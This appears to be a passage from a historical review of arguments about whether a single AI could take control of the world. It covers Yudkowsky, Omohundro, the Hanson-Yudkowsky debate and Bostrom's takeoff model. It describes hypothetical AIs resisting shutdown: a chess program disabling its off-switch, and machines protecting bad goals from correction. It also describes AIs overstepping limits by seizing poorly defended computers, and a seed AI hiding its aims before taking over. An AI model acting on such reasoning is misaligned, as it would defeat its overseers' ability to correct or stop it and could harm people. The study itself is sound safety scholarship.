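*The Plan to Singularity* began as a plan for a whole industry. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he proposed an open-source design that programmers everywhere could improve. He wanted businesses to pay for its development by using it to make software more cheaply. At the end, a central team would quietly run the finished program on the best computer it could rent. He set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would destroy humanity first.

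Yudkowsky abandoned the industry soon after the July 2000 founding of the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote in a note added to the plan that a private team would now design the seed AI, because he understood the problem better and thought it might take fewer resources.

This change is very important to the claim that only one system counts. If building a seed AI takes an industry, many companies will already have most of the components when the first one succeeds, but if a small team can do it, the rest of the world may be years behind and unaware that there is a race.

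The way a seed AI improves also favours a single winner. When a company invents a better chip, it sells it, and rivals can study it. A seed AI improves by changing its own code, and those changes never have to leave the machine. But the argument works only if the AI also improves quickly. A seed AI that took ten years, or had to buy tools and knowledge from others, would give its rivals many chances to catch up, as Hanson later argued.

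Yudkowsky originally wanted a single winner. His plan defined success as the existence of "at least one transhuman" powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. He expected such a mind to develop nanotechnology in anywhere from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks, then disable the world's nuclear weapons. He later became more worried about the machine's goals but kept this account of its power.

### Getting the goals right first

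By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer relied on intelligence to produce good goals. His almost book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is about how to design a machine that has them. He had planned it as a short companion to a paper on seed AI, but according to *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), it took eight months and grew to more than twice the length of the rest of that paper.

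In this design, the AI's ultimate goal is "Friendliness", which means roughly benefiting people and not harming them. It values everything else only as a means to that goal. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI assigns a desirability of 14.81 to an action, so an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action gets a desirability of 12.29. The event loses its value if it stops being useful. Likewise, the AI values its own survival only while surviving is useful. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness comes from evolution, which selects individuals that look after themselves, and that an AI would not be selfish unless someone made it so.

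Yudkowsky also explained why he planned for extreme scenarios by comparing AI design to bridge design. A bridge engineer assumes more and heavier traffic than a forecaster would predict. In the same way, Yudkowsky told AI designers to assume that takeoff would last weeks or hours, that nobody could pull the plug, and that they had to "get it right the first time". By this standard, a single AI was the easy case, and the cautious assumption was a large number of AIs with different goals, because one bad AI among millions might severely damage humanity.

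Yudkowsky considered a very fast takeoff the most likely outcome, not just a cautious assumption for engineering. His "default" scenario was a single seed AI with, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

He also argued that a world of many superintelligences would not last, because as more were created, one would eventually be an aggressor. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being one, the chance of at least one aggressor would be about 63 per cent among a hundred and over 99 per cent among five hundred. And if defence were so strong that no aggressor could win, nobody could stop a cruel AI from torturing the minds under its control. Yudkowsky therefore thought a Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space, which would prevent people from harming one another and otherwise leave them free.

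The argument about aggressors assumes that a single aggressor can defeat everyone outside the strongest defences before the others respond. If a group of well-meaning AIs could inspect each newcomer and jointly restrain a dangerous one, its arrival would not be catastrophic. Yudkowsky could reply that such a group would amount to a Sysop with several members. Unlike a single AI, though, a group whose members check one another has some protection against a mistake in any one member's goals.

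That possibility of a mistake is why a seed AI's goals need so much attention before it starts. It judges each proposed change to itself by its current goals. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want those people to die. A machine with bad goals would protect those goals for the same reason. Yudkowsky thought programmers would almost certainly make errors when specifying its values, so the most important part of the design was making the machine want people to correct it.

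One of his precautions was an "improvements counter". If a program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it would stop improving itself once it had made 50,000 that nobody had checked, then save its work and shut down at 51,000. The program would check the count after every improvement, because it could change a lot in an hour. Yudkowsky found it disturbing that nobody had taken any such precaution with Eurisko, which was safe only because a takeoff turned out to be impossible.

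The precaution works only until the program is clever enough to notice and remove the counter. After that, the limit holds only if the program agrees that it is a good idea. Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the AI's goal. The AI would work out, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky wrote for a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in a collection on global catastrophes. In it, he reversed the attitude of his 1996 messages. The disaster he now wanted to prevent was a powerful AI killing everyone for their atoms, which it could do without hating them.

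The chapter uses numbers to compare self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, the first one produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. At 1.0006, the ten-thousandth round contains about 400 times as many improvements as the first, and the number keeps rising. A tiny difference in design could therefore determine whether a program stops improving or takes off. The comparison shows how a takeoff could surprise the program's makers, but nobody had measured the equivalent number for an AI.

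Yudkowsky then described several ways the first AI to pass some threshold could shape everything afterwards. In one, no other project's AI starts improving itself in time. In another, two AIs are only days apart, but the leader develops nanotechnology six hours before its rival and uses it to stop the rival's work. Six hours is enough only because the nanotechnology works almost immediately.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve itself, that a single AI could come out ahead of all others, and that it could gain the power to take control. He largely assumed that the machine would be an agent with a stable goal, and spent much more effort showing that the goal might be wrong. For example, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training an AI to value human happiness, as people show it in their faces and voices. Yudkowsky warned that such a machine might fill the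 galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

Responding to a draft by Yudkowsky, Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. The distinction is fair, but with many learning methods a machine could still learn to value a sign of happiness instead of happiness itself.

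### From almost any goal to self-protection

In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that giving an AI a harmless goal is not enough to make it safe. He identified several "drives" that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless their designers counteract them: to improve themselves, act rationally, preserve their utility functions, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

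Suppose a chess program's only goal is to win as many games as possible. It is due to play 1,000 games and can expect to win 60 per cent of them, or 600. Its operators then decide to toss a coin and switch the program off before the first game if the coin lands heads, which cuts the expected number of wins to 300. If the program can disable the switch in the time it takes to play ten games, it will play 990 and can expect to win 594. If it then spends another fifty games' worth of time taking over computers that raise its success rate to 80 per cent, it will play 940 and can expect to win 752. The program therefore has reasons to resist its operators and seize computers, although neither is part of its goal.

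The result depends on several assumptions. The program's goal has to cover all its future games, and its model of the world has to include the fact that it is a machine someone can switch off. It needs some way to act outside chess, and its goal must not penalize doing so. It also needs a good chance of success. If a failed attempt means certain shutdown, disabling the switch is worthwhile only if it works more than about 51 per cent of the time. A program with this goal would therefore do better to cooperate unless it were strong enough to succeed that often.

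Some goals do not lead to these drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. A more practical exception is a program with a limited task, such as choosing the best move in one position and then stopping.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, calls the concern misguided. It takes Omohundro to mean that AIs "of the kind we already have" will treat any means as justified by their goals. An ordinary chess program won't, because it has no representation of operators or spare computers. But Omohundro's claim is about sufficiently advanced systems, so present programs are a poor test of it. It is harder to say whether more advanced systems will have open-ended goals. Omohundro mostly assumed that they would behave like the ideal agents of economic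 theory.

Omohundro's argument fills a gap in Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had said in 2001 that an AI would have no selfish instincts. Omohundro showed how such an AI could still resist being switched off, because it can do more for its goal if it keeps running. The drives he described also give an AI a reason to start improving itself and to keep its goals as it does so.

They do not explain why there would be only one such AI. If many AIs had comparable power, each would have the same reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and attacking the others might be a bad way to do either. Yudkowsky had made this point in *Creating Friendly AI*, writing that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to cooperate with its approximate equals. He expected that reason to cooperate to disappear once the AI became powerful enough to do without them.

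## The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, 2008 to 2013

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated their differences in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange and a face-to-face debate from 2011 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, very steep rise in an AI's ability.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

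Yudkowsky noted that most critics doubted the speed of the change, which he expected to take weeks or hours. Hanson instead disputed that it would be local, meaning that one project would race ahead while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. He expected the whole economy to start doubling every month or so. Both men therefore expected drastic change, and they mainly debated whether only one system would matter.

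### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, using each version to make the next and keeping the main improvements to itself. Eventually, it expects its costs to be so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

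The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such an important technology. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

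Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He argued that anyone who thinks UberTool's plan is absurd needs to explain why a small team of AIs could succeed with the same plan.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the most important part of the loop, the brains people used to do the hard thinking. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, a tool he expected to make writers 20 per cent more productive would make them only 2 per cent more productive. A small team also gets most of the advances it uses from outside. If it produces 1 per cent of them itself, becoming 50 per cent better at producing them speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 per cent.

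This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also implies that an AI program can get far ahead of the rest of the world only once it does nearly all the work of improving itself. Until then, most of its progress still comes from the large community Hanson describes, which can supply the same advances to its rivals.

### Lumpy and spread-out innovation

Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field is ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger when competitors have unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called "lumpy" design. It tends to be smaller when competitors copy each other, buy from each other and use the same standards.

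He used these factors to explain why some past innovations had a single winner and others did not. Useful genes rarely pass between species, so when early humans acquired better brains, chimpanzees could not copy them. But people could copy their neighbours' farms and factories, so the gains from those spread much more evenly. Hanson expected AI to resemble farming and industry unless some new barrier kept information from leaking.

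In a 2010 post that the book reprints, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised. In principle, someone with a deep theory of cities could build a better one on empty land, collect trillions from the people who moved there, and use the money to develop an even better theory. Nobody fears this, because a city works well only if its builders get many details right. Hanson thought the same was true of minds, and that nobody understands how their parts depend on one another well enough to redesign them all at once.

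The comparison leaves out an advantage of software. A developer can easily copy a program, change it, test it and throw it away, but nobody can do this with New York. Many such trials might make up for the lack of a theory. They would still produce the kind of gradual improvement that Hanson described, though possibly much faster.

### Yudkowsky's argument from brains

Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were poor precedents for AI because human brains of almost unchanged design had produced both, whereas an AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would change the source of progress. He considered only the origin of life comparable in size, and thought even that was too different to support a forecast.

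Yudkowsky used evolution as evidence for the benefits of better thinking. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and natural selection produced it within a few million years through small, blind changes. Yet humans can do things no chimpanzee can. Yudkowsky inferred that modest changes to a brain can have very large effects, and that evolution had not reached diminishing returns by the time it produced human intelligence.

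He also expected a few insights to matter greatly. Calculus made a whole range of physics problems easier at once, and an AI that learned to do AI research might find similar shortcuts. It could also improve suddenly by finding a large untapped resource. In one of his examples, an AI calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years, so it first takes over poorly defended computers across the internet.

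Yudkowsky argued that blind evolution had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and that those brains had improved technology at an accelerating rate. If technology then began to improve the minds that produced it, he expected progress to either stall or explode, because only a very exact pattern of diminishing returns would keep it at a speed people could follow.

Hanson compared this to a business plan that uses many models of demand to conclude that sales will either stay tiny or reach billions. Investors rightly distrust such plans, because very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, even when many models show that they could. He also thought the modest difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far too little evidence that returns do not diminish.

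In 2011 Hanson added that culture explains much of humanity's power. If a group of people with somewhat better brains had to start from nothing in a forest, he said, ordinary humans would still outcompete them with their accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky could answer that chimpanzees never accumulated such knowledge because they lacked the right kind of brain. If both are right, comparing chimpanzees with humans shows how much a species gains when it first becomes able to build up a culture, but much less about what a mind would gain from further improvements.

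Hanson and Yudkowsky also had an underlying disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had tested for decades on familiar cases, and thought new theories were least trustworthy when applied to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked him whether computer chips would still have improved on the same schedule if, from 1970, the researchers designing them had themselves been running on the latest chips. That seems unlikely, and Hanson agreed that faster workers should speed up growth. But the example assumes that the researchers are already computer programs, and it leaves open whether one company would keep the benefit.

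### Would improvements stay in one place?

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would have difficulty trading improvements, so each AI's gains would mostly stay within it. The designs of 2008 differed so much that one program could rarely use what another had learned. Even two copies of the same program might form separate ideas of an apple and then be unable to exchange them directly.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many different designs, such as steam-powered cars, and then converge on a few that work. He argued that as AI converged too, sharing would become easier.

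Yudkowsky also argued that AI would endanger humans even if Hanson was right about competition and no single AI won. Even if AIs traded improvements freely, nobody could install them in human brains. Humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in", and would fall further behind.

Carl Shulman, who contributed two guest posts, argued that Hanson's own forecast could lead to a single winner. In Hanson's economy of brain emulations, whole groups of copies would face deletion whenever better-trained copies replaced them. If their owners could make them accept this, Shulman argued, a government could use equally obedient copies to take over the world. Hanson thought much milder controls would be enough, such as choosing people with no history of revolt and fitting devices that disable a copy's hardware when its lease ends. That is a good reason to think his economy could work without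 total obedience, but it does not rule out Shulman's case, in which a secret government project with a six-month lead sets out to make its copies totally obedient.

### The return on better thinking

After the debate, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the central question more precisely in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes when it works on improving its own thinking, and how much that improvement helps with the next one.

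In an example of low returns from the 2008 posts, a program that makes other programs run faster works on its own code and becomes 20 per cent faster. The extra speed lets it find a few more improvements, which bring the total gain to 24 per cent, then 24.8 per cent, but it never gets past 25 per cent. If AI works like this, each system soon needs outside help, and progress depends on many people and companies. If returns are high, an AI may instead improve enormously on its own.

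Yudkowsky wanted each side to draw a curve showing how much improvement it thought a given investment would bring, and to say which curves history had already ruled out. MIRI's announcement of the report mentions human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs as possible evidence. This evidence is hard to interpret. For example, Yudkowsky took the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that extra brain tissue had become more worthwhile, presumably because evolution had found better ways to wire it. He did not treat that growth as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size.

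The proposal improved on the debate because both sides would have to make claims that evidence could contradict. But even a reliable curve would not show who gets the returns. Suppose a hundred developers each find one improvement a month, and each improvement makes any AI 1 per cent better. If they share everything, their AIs become about 2.7 times better every month. A developer that works alone improves by only 1 per cent a month and soon falls far behind. One that uses everybody else's improvements but hides its own is about 13 per cent ahead of the others after a year.

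Returns are high in this example, but nobody takes over the world. A single winner would need another advantage, such as improvements that others cannot copy, or a lead that lets it find more improvements than all its rivals combined. Yudkowsky offered his argument about incompatible designs as a reason to expect the first advantage.

### Hanson's restatement in 2019

Hanson returned to the subject in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a comment on Drexler's proposal to get general ability from many task-focused services. Hanson distinguished lumpiness in innovation from lumpiness in tasks. In the debate, he had argued that innovations are rarely large enough for one small project to get far ahead. Drexler was arguing that tasks can be divided so that no single system needs a very wide scope. Critics of Drexler replied that one unified system might work better than many narrow ones.

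Hanson compared this to the prediction by Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels that a few giant firms would run everything. Economists have since studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Firms tend to grow when their activities need close coordination or when contracts with outsiders are hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Hanson expected AI services to follow the same pattern. He added that anyone who feared very large AI firms should try to remove the patent pools, regulatory costs and taxes that favour large firms.

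The comparison is a reason to expect many systems only if coordination stays about as hard with AI as it is now. Human organisations become harder to manage as they grow, partly because employees know and want different things. Copies of one AI might have less trouble with these differences, in which case the efficient size of an organisation could be much larger.

### Which predictions people can check

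Both men made predictions about how people would build AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on LessWrong, scores several of them by comparing how much later events would have surprised someone who held each man's view. The table draws partly on that review.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a vast database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky was right |
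| Which will come first, brain emulation or AI that people design? | Probably emulation | Probably AI | Yudkowsky was right |
| Will AI designs become more alike? | Yes | Not before takeoff | Hanson was right |
| Will progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Much less than on better methods | Mostly Hanson |
| Will AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Yes | Much less than Hanson thought | Disputed |
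| Will progress come from a few big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes, perhaps about ten | Disputed |
| Will one project suddenly overtake the world? | Less than 1 per cent likely | More than 10 per cent likely | Still open |

The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall, though several readers disagreed. Hanson was right that most developers would settle on similar neural networks and borrow one another's methods. But readers pointed out that developers still cannot easily combine the knowledge of two separately trained language models. The borrowing of methods matters more for the debate than this limit, because a rival that can copy a method does not need the leader's trained model to catch up.

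Yudkowsky's largest error was about hardware. In 2008 he guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. As a forecast of how people would build AI, this was wrong, because the most successful systems have needed huge amounts of computing power to train. One reader replied that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. That may be true, and nobody knows how little hardware an ideal design would need.

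The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this in his favour. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without such knowledge. Language models, which are far more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

The main question remains open, even though AI has begun to speed up AI research. The need for computing power makes Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a small team in a basement overtakes everyone, less likely. It also limits the race to developers who can afford the hardware, and Hanson listed unequal resources first among the things that help one competitor pull away from the rest.

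## Bostrom's singleton and the speed of takeoff, 1998 to 2014

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated on blogs whether one AI project could overtake the rest of the world. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom treated this as one of several ways the world could come under a single authority. His 2014 book set out the argument and reached readers far beyond those blogs. Few academics had joined the discussion until then. In 2010 Chalmers noted that people had mostly discussed the intelligence explosion on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by Yudkowsky's institute. He listed Bostrom, whose work dated from 1998, among the exceptions.

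### A single authority that need not be an AI

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly machine that nobody could overpower would all qualify.

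A singleton might not have a government. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, they would together count as a singleton. The same would be true if followers of a moral code favoured one another, so that everyone else gained by joining. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers only the last two claims of the single-agent picture, that one system matters and that it gains control. A singleton need not be a machine, improve itself or have one set of goals throughout. Bostrom wrote that it could contain many independent agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does.

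Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad. A good one could prevent arms races and stop one state from using a new technology to dominate the rest. If a singleton went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it, and no better-run neighbour would exist to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set an example. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies had grown from bands into chiefdoms, states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence, because the last step would require powerful states to give up their independence, and the break-up of empires in the twentieth century increased the number of states.

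In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) kept the wide definition and added "even an alien overlord" to the examples. LessWrong's glossary entry *Singleton* also gives a world government with surveillance and mind control as a possible case. Readers who took the word to mean a lone AI were using a narrower sense than its definition gives.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In the book, Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence:

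- **Speed:** a mind like a human one, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective:** a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system.
- **Quality:** a mind at least as fast as a human one and much more intelligent, by at least the margin that separates people from chimpanzees or dolphins.

Bostrom's example of collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 living geniuses. It counts as a superintelligence although nobody is in charge and its inhabitants want different things. Bostrom added that such a society might solve problems very well and still be unwise enough to destroy itself.

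Any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. The inhabitants of MegaEarth might also improve their communication until they became a single mind. A world could therefore begin with a collective superintelligence and end with a unified one, though that further step might never happen.

Bostrom considered whole brain emulation as well as several of the routes Vinge listed. He thought it had a strong chance of succeeding eventually, because it mainly needed steady improvements to existing technology. He still expected AI to arrive first, since researchers could use partial emulations to build AIs modelled on the brain.

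### Why intelligence might not bring good goals

Two theses connect this account of ability to danger. Brundage (2015) explains them in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent as intelligent as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. In 1998, by contrast, Yudkowsky thought that sufficiently intelligent minds would probably give up arbitrary goals.

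The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, much like Omohundro's drives. If both theses are true, people cannot count on a superintelligent agent to discover good goals by itself, and an agent with bad goals would have reasons to resist correction.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it gives no probability that developers will build a dangerous one. Both theses assume an agent with final goals. They support the claim that such an agent could be dangerous, but do not show that a superintelligence would be an agent. MegaEarth, for example, is a superintelligence that is not an agent.

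### The takeoff equation

Bostrom summarised the speed of takeoff in one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If twice as much effort produces the same gain, recalcitrance has doubled.

The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At first, people do most of the work. If the system keeps improving, it may reach a "crossover" point, after which it contributes more than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in its intelligence also adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

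Suppose that the system does all the work and that its effort equals its intelligence, *I*. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out. Then d*I*/d*t* = *c*, and growth is linear.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*². The solution is *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *cI*₀*t*), where *I*₀ is the starting level, and it becomes infinite at time 1/(*cI*₀).

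With *c* = 0.5 a year and *I*₀ = 1, the last case reaches infinity after two years. The three cases look similar for the first year and then separate quickly:

| Time | Rising recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 years | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 1.95 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 1.98 years | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
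| 10 years | 6 | 148 | No value |

Bostrom's own example resembles the falling case but includes human effort. People work on the system at a constant rate, and its ability doubles every 18 months until it reaches the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. The system is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months of the crossover, and the formula gives infinite capability at 18 months. Bostrom expected physical limits to slow the process before then, and said the example was only an illustration.

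The assumption of falling recalcitrance comes from the history of computing. As *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explains, recalcitrance of 1/*I* means that a fixed team with a constant budget doubles the system's ability at regular intervals. Computing power did double regularly, but the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that keeping up the pace took more and more labour and capital. If effort grew as fast as computing power, the record also fits constant recalcitrance, which gives exponential growth that does not reach infinity in finite time.

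Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. Once somebody has the right software, it may be easy to buy more computers for it. A program that first ran on a personal computer could get thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. There might also be a large store of knowledge the system had not yet used. He imagined an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads far faster, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

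A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a system would not already have read most of the internet on its way to the human level. Developers would presumably use readily available knowledge and cheap hardware as soon as these helped. The objection proved right for language models, which were trained on huge amounts of text from the start. Bostrom had allowed for something similar with hardware, writing that the first human-level AI might need expensive supercomputers that its makers could not easily add more of.

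A more basic criticism in the same discussion is that many promising projects attract more effort without ever producing more of the useful ideas they rely on than the rest of the world does. The argument requires estimates of how large the effort would become and how much would be enough to reach the crossover, and the book provides neither. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suggested that intelligence might instead meet a "wall" of rapidly growing complexity, which in the equation would be a steep rise in recalcitrance.

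### From a fast takeoff to a single winner

The equation has no term for the number of systems. *I* could be the intelligence of one machine or the combined ability of an industry, and a thousand companies could each have a system that grows in the same way. Bostrom argued for a single winner by comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next.

Suppose the leader starts its takeoff six months before its rival. If takeoff lasts one week, the leader finishes about 25 weeks before the rival begins, and for all that time it has the only superintelligence in the world. If takeoff lasts five years, the two takeoffs overlap for four and a half years, and the rival is six months from finishing when the leader is done.

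The leader could still win in the slower case if most of the gains come at the end. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts one year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

If a rival follows the same path as the leader six months later, the gap between them depends on the pattern of growth, as the three cases in the table show. With constant recalcitrance, the rival always has about 78 per cent of the leader's intelligence. With rising recalcitrance, that percentage rises over time. With falling recalcitrance, the rival's intelligence is still below 4 when the leader's reaches 100.

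To estimate realistic gaps between competing projects, Bostrom looked at six technologies in the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the atomic bomb and satellites. The second country followed the first after about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A one-week takeoff would fit into even the shortest gap. He concluded that two projects were very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that either one project or several could go through a moderate one, and that several would probably go through a slow one together. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) gives his ranges as minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow.

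Rivals might also copy the leader, as Hanson had argued. Bostrom replied that copying becomes harder once they fall too far behind, just as a cyclist who drops too far behind the group loses its shelter from the wind. An AI might keep secrets better than a company because it has no unhappy employees for rivals to hire. But rivals could steal from the human project around it, and in Bostrom's own account of the nuclear and space races, spying often helped the country that was behind.

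A lead matters most if it gives the leader what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. The leader must still choose to use that advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, although John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could outvote it.

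Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained than humans. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of those 60 can then exclude the other 25. A unified AI would not have this problem. Better technology might also reduce the harm from a takeover, for example by letting the leader disarm every other country without killing anyone.

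This part of the argument depends on the first two claims of the single-agent picture, because only an agent with coherent goals would be free of internal rivalry, and only some goals would make it so willing to gamble. A government that gained the same lead through obedient AI tools would still have leaders with human fears, though they could be tempted if conquest became easier.

In the book's takeover scenario, a seed AI improves itself rapidly, hides its aims while it gathers money, computers and human helpers, and then acts openly, perhaps with self-replicating weapons. Bostrom assumed from the start that the machine wants power and has "as yet no peers". The scenario therefore shows what could follow from those assumptions, but it is not evidence that they are true.

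### A world with many superintelligences

Bostrom gave one of the fifteen chapters of *Superintelligence* to a multipolar outcome, in which several superintelligent powers compete. He considered it because some people hoped that powerful AIs would keep one another in check, and because such a world might come about whether or not anyone wanted it.

Bostrom started from Hanson's economy of cheap digital workers, in which most people can no longer earn a living. The closest precedent is the fall in the US horse population from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had replaced horses. Unlike horses, people own property. About 30 per cent of world income goes to the owners of capital, and this share would approach 100 per cent if machines did all the work.

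Hanson had thought that even a small share of the new wealth would keep a person comfortable, but population growth could eventually make each share too small. Many digital workers might exist for a single day, because replacing a tired copy with a fresh one would be cheaper than letting it rest. Competition might also remove whatever did not make workers more productive, including play, humour and perhaps consciousness. This could happen without anyone choosing it or any single machine taking over.

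Bostrom then argued that a multipolar world might not last. A second breakthrough could turn a lead of a few days into a decisive one, because research would by then move thousands or millions of times faster. Groups of copies that Shulman called "superorganisms", whose members cared only about a shared goal, could grow far larger than human organisations without disloyalty and office politics. Competing powers might also unite by treaty to avoid war, if each could verify that the others were complying.

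These are reasons to expect fewer and larger powers, but not necessarily one, because several superorganisms could grow at the same time. Bostrom admitted that the second breakthrough would give no special advantage if spying and copying sped up as much as research did. The chapter is mostly about wages, population and the route to a singleton. Later work on many AIs examined other ways their interactions could cause disasters.

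### The book's hedges and its readers

Bostrom warned in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points were "probably wrong", and said he had placed every "might" and "probably" with care. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one but did not rule out a slow one. He gave no probability that a single AI would win.

Some readers kept these qualifications. Brundage called the book highly tentative and wrote that it "hardly settles the issue" of whether one project could overtake the rest. He also complained that newspaper articles tried to refute it by listing things AI could not yet do. Bostrom had argued that making a superintelligence safe could take so long that researchers should start decades early. That argument persuaded some wealthy people. By the time of the review, Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on the problem, including $1.5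 million intended for a centre led by Bostrom.

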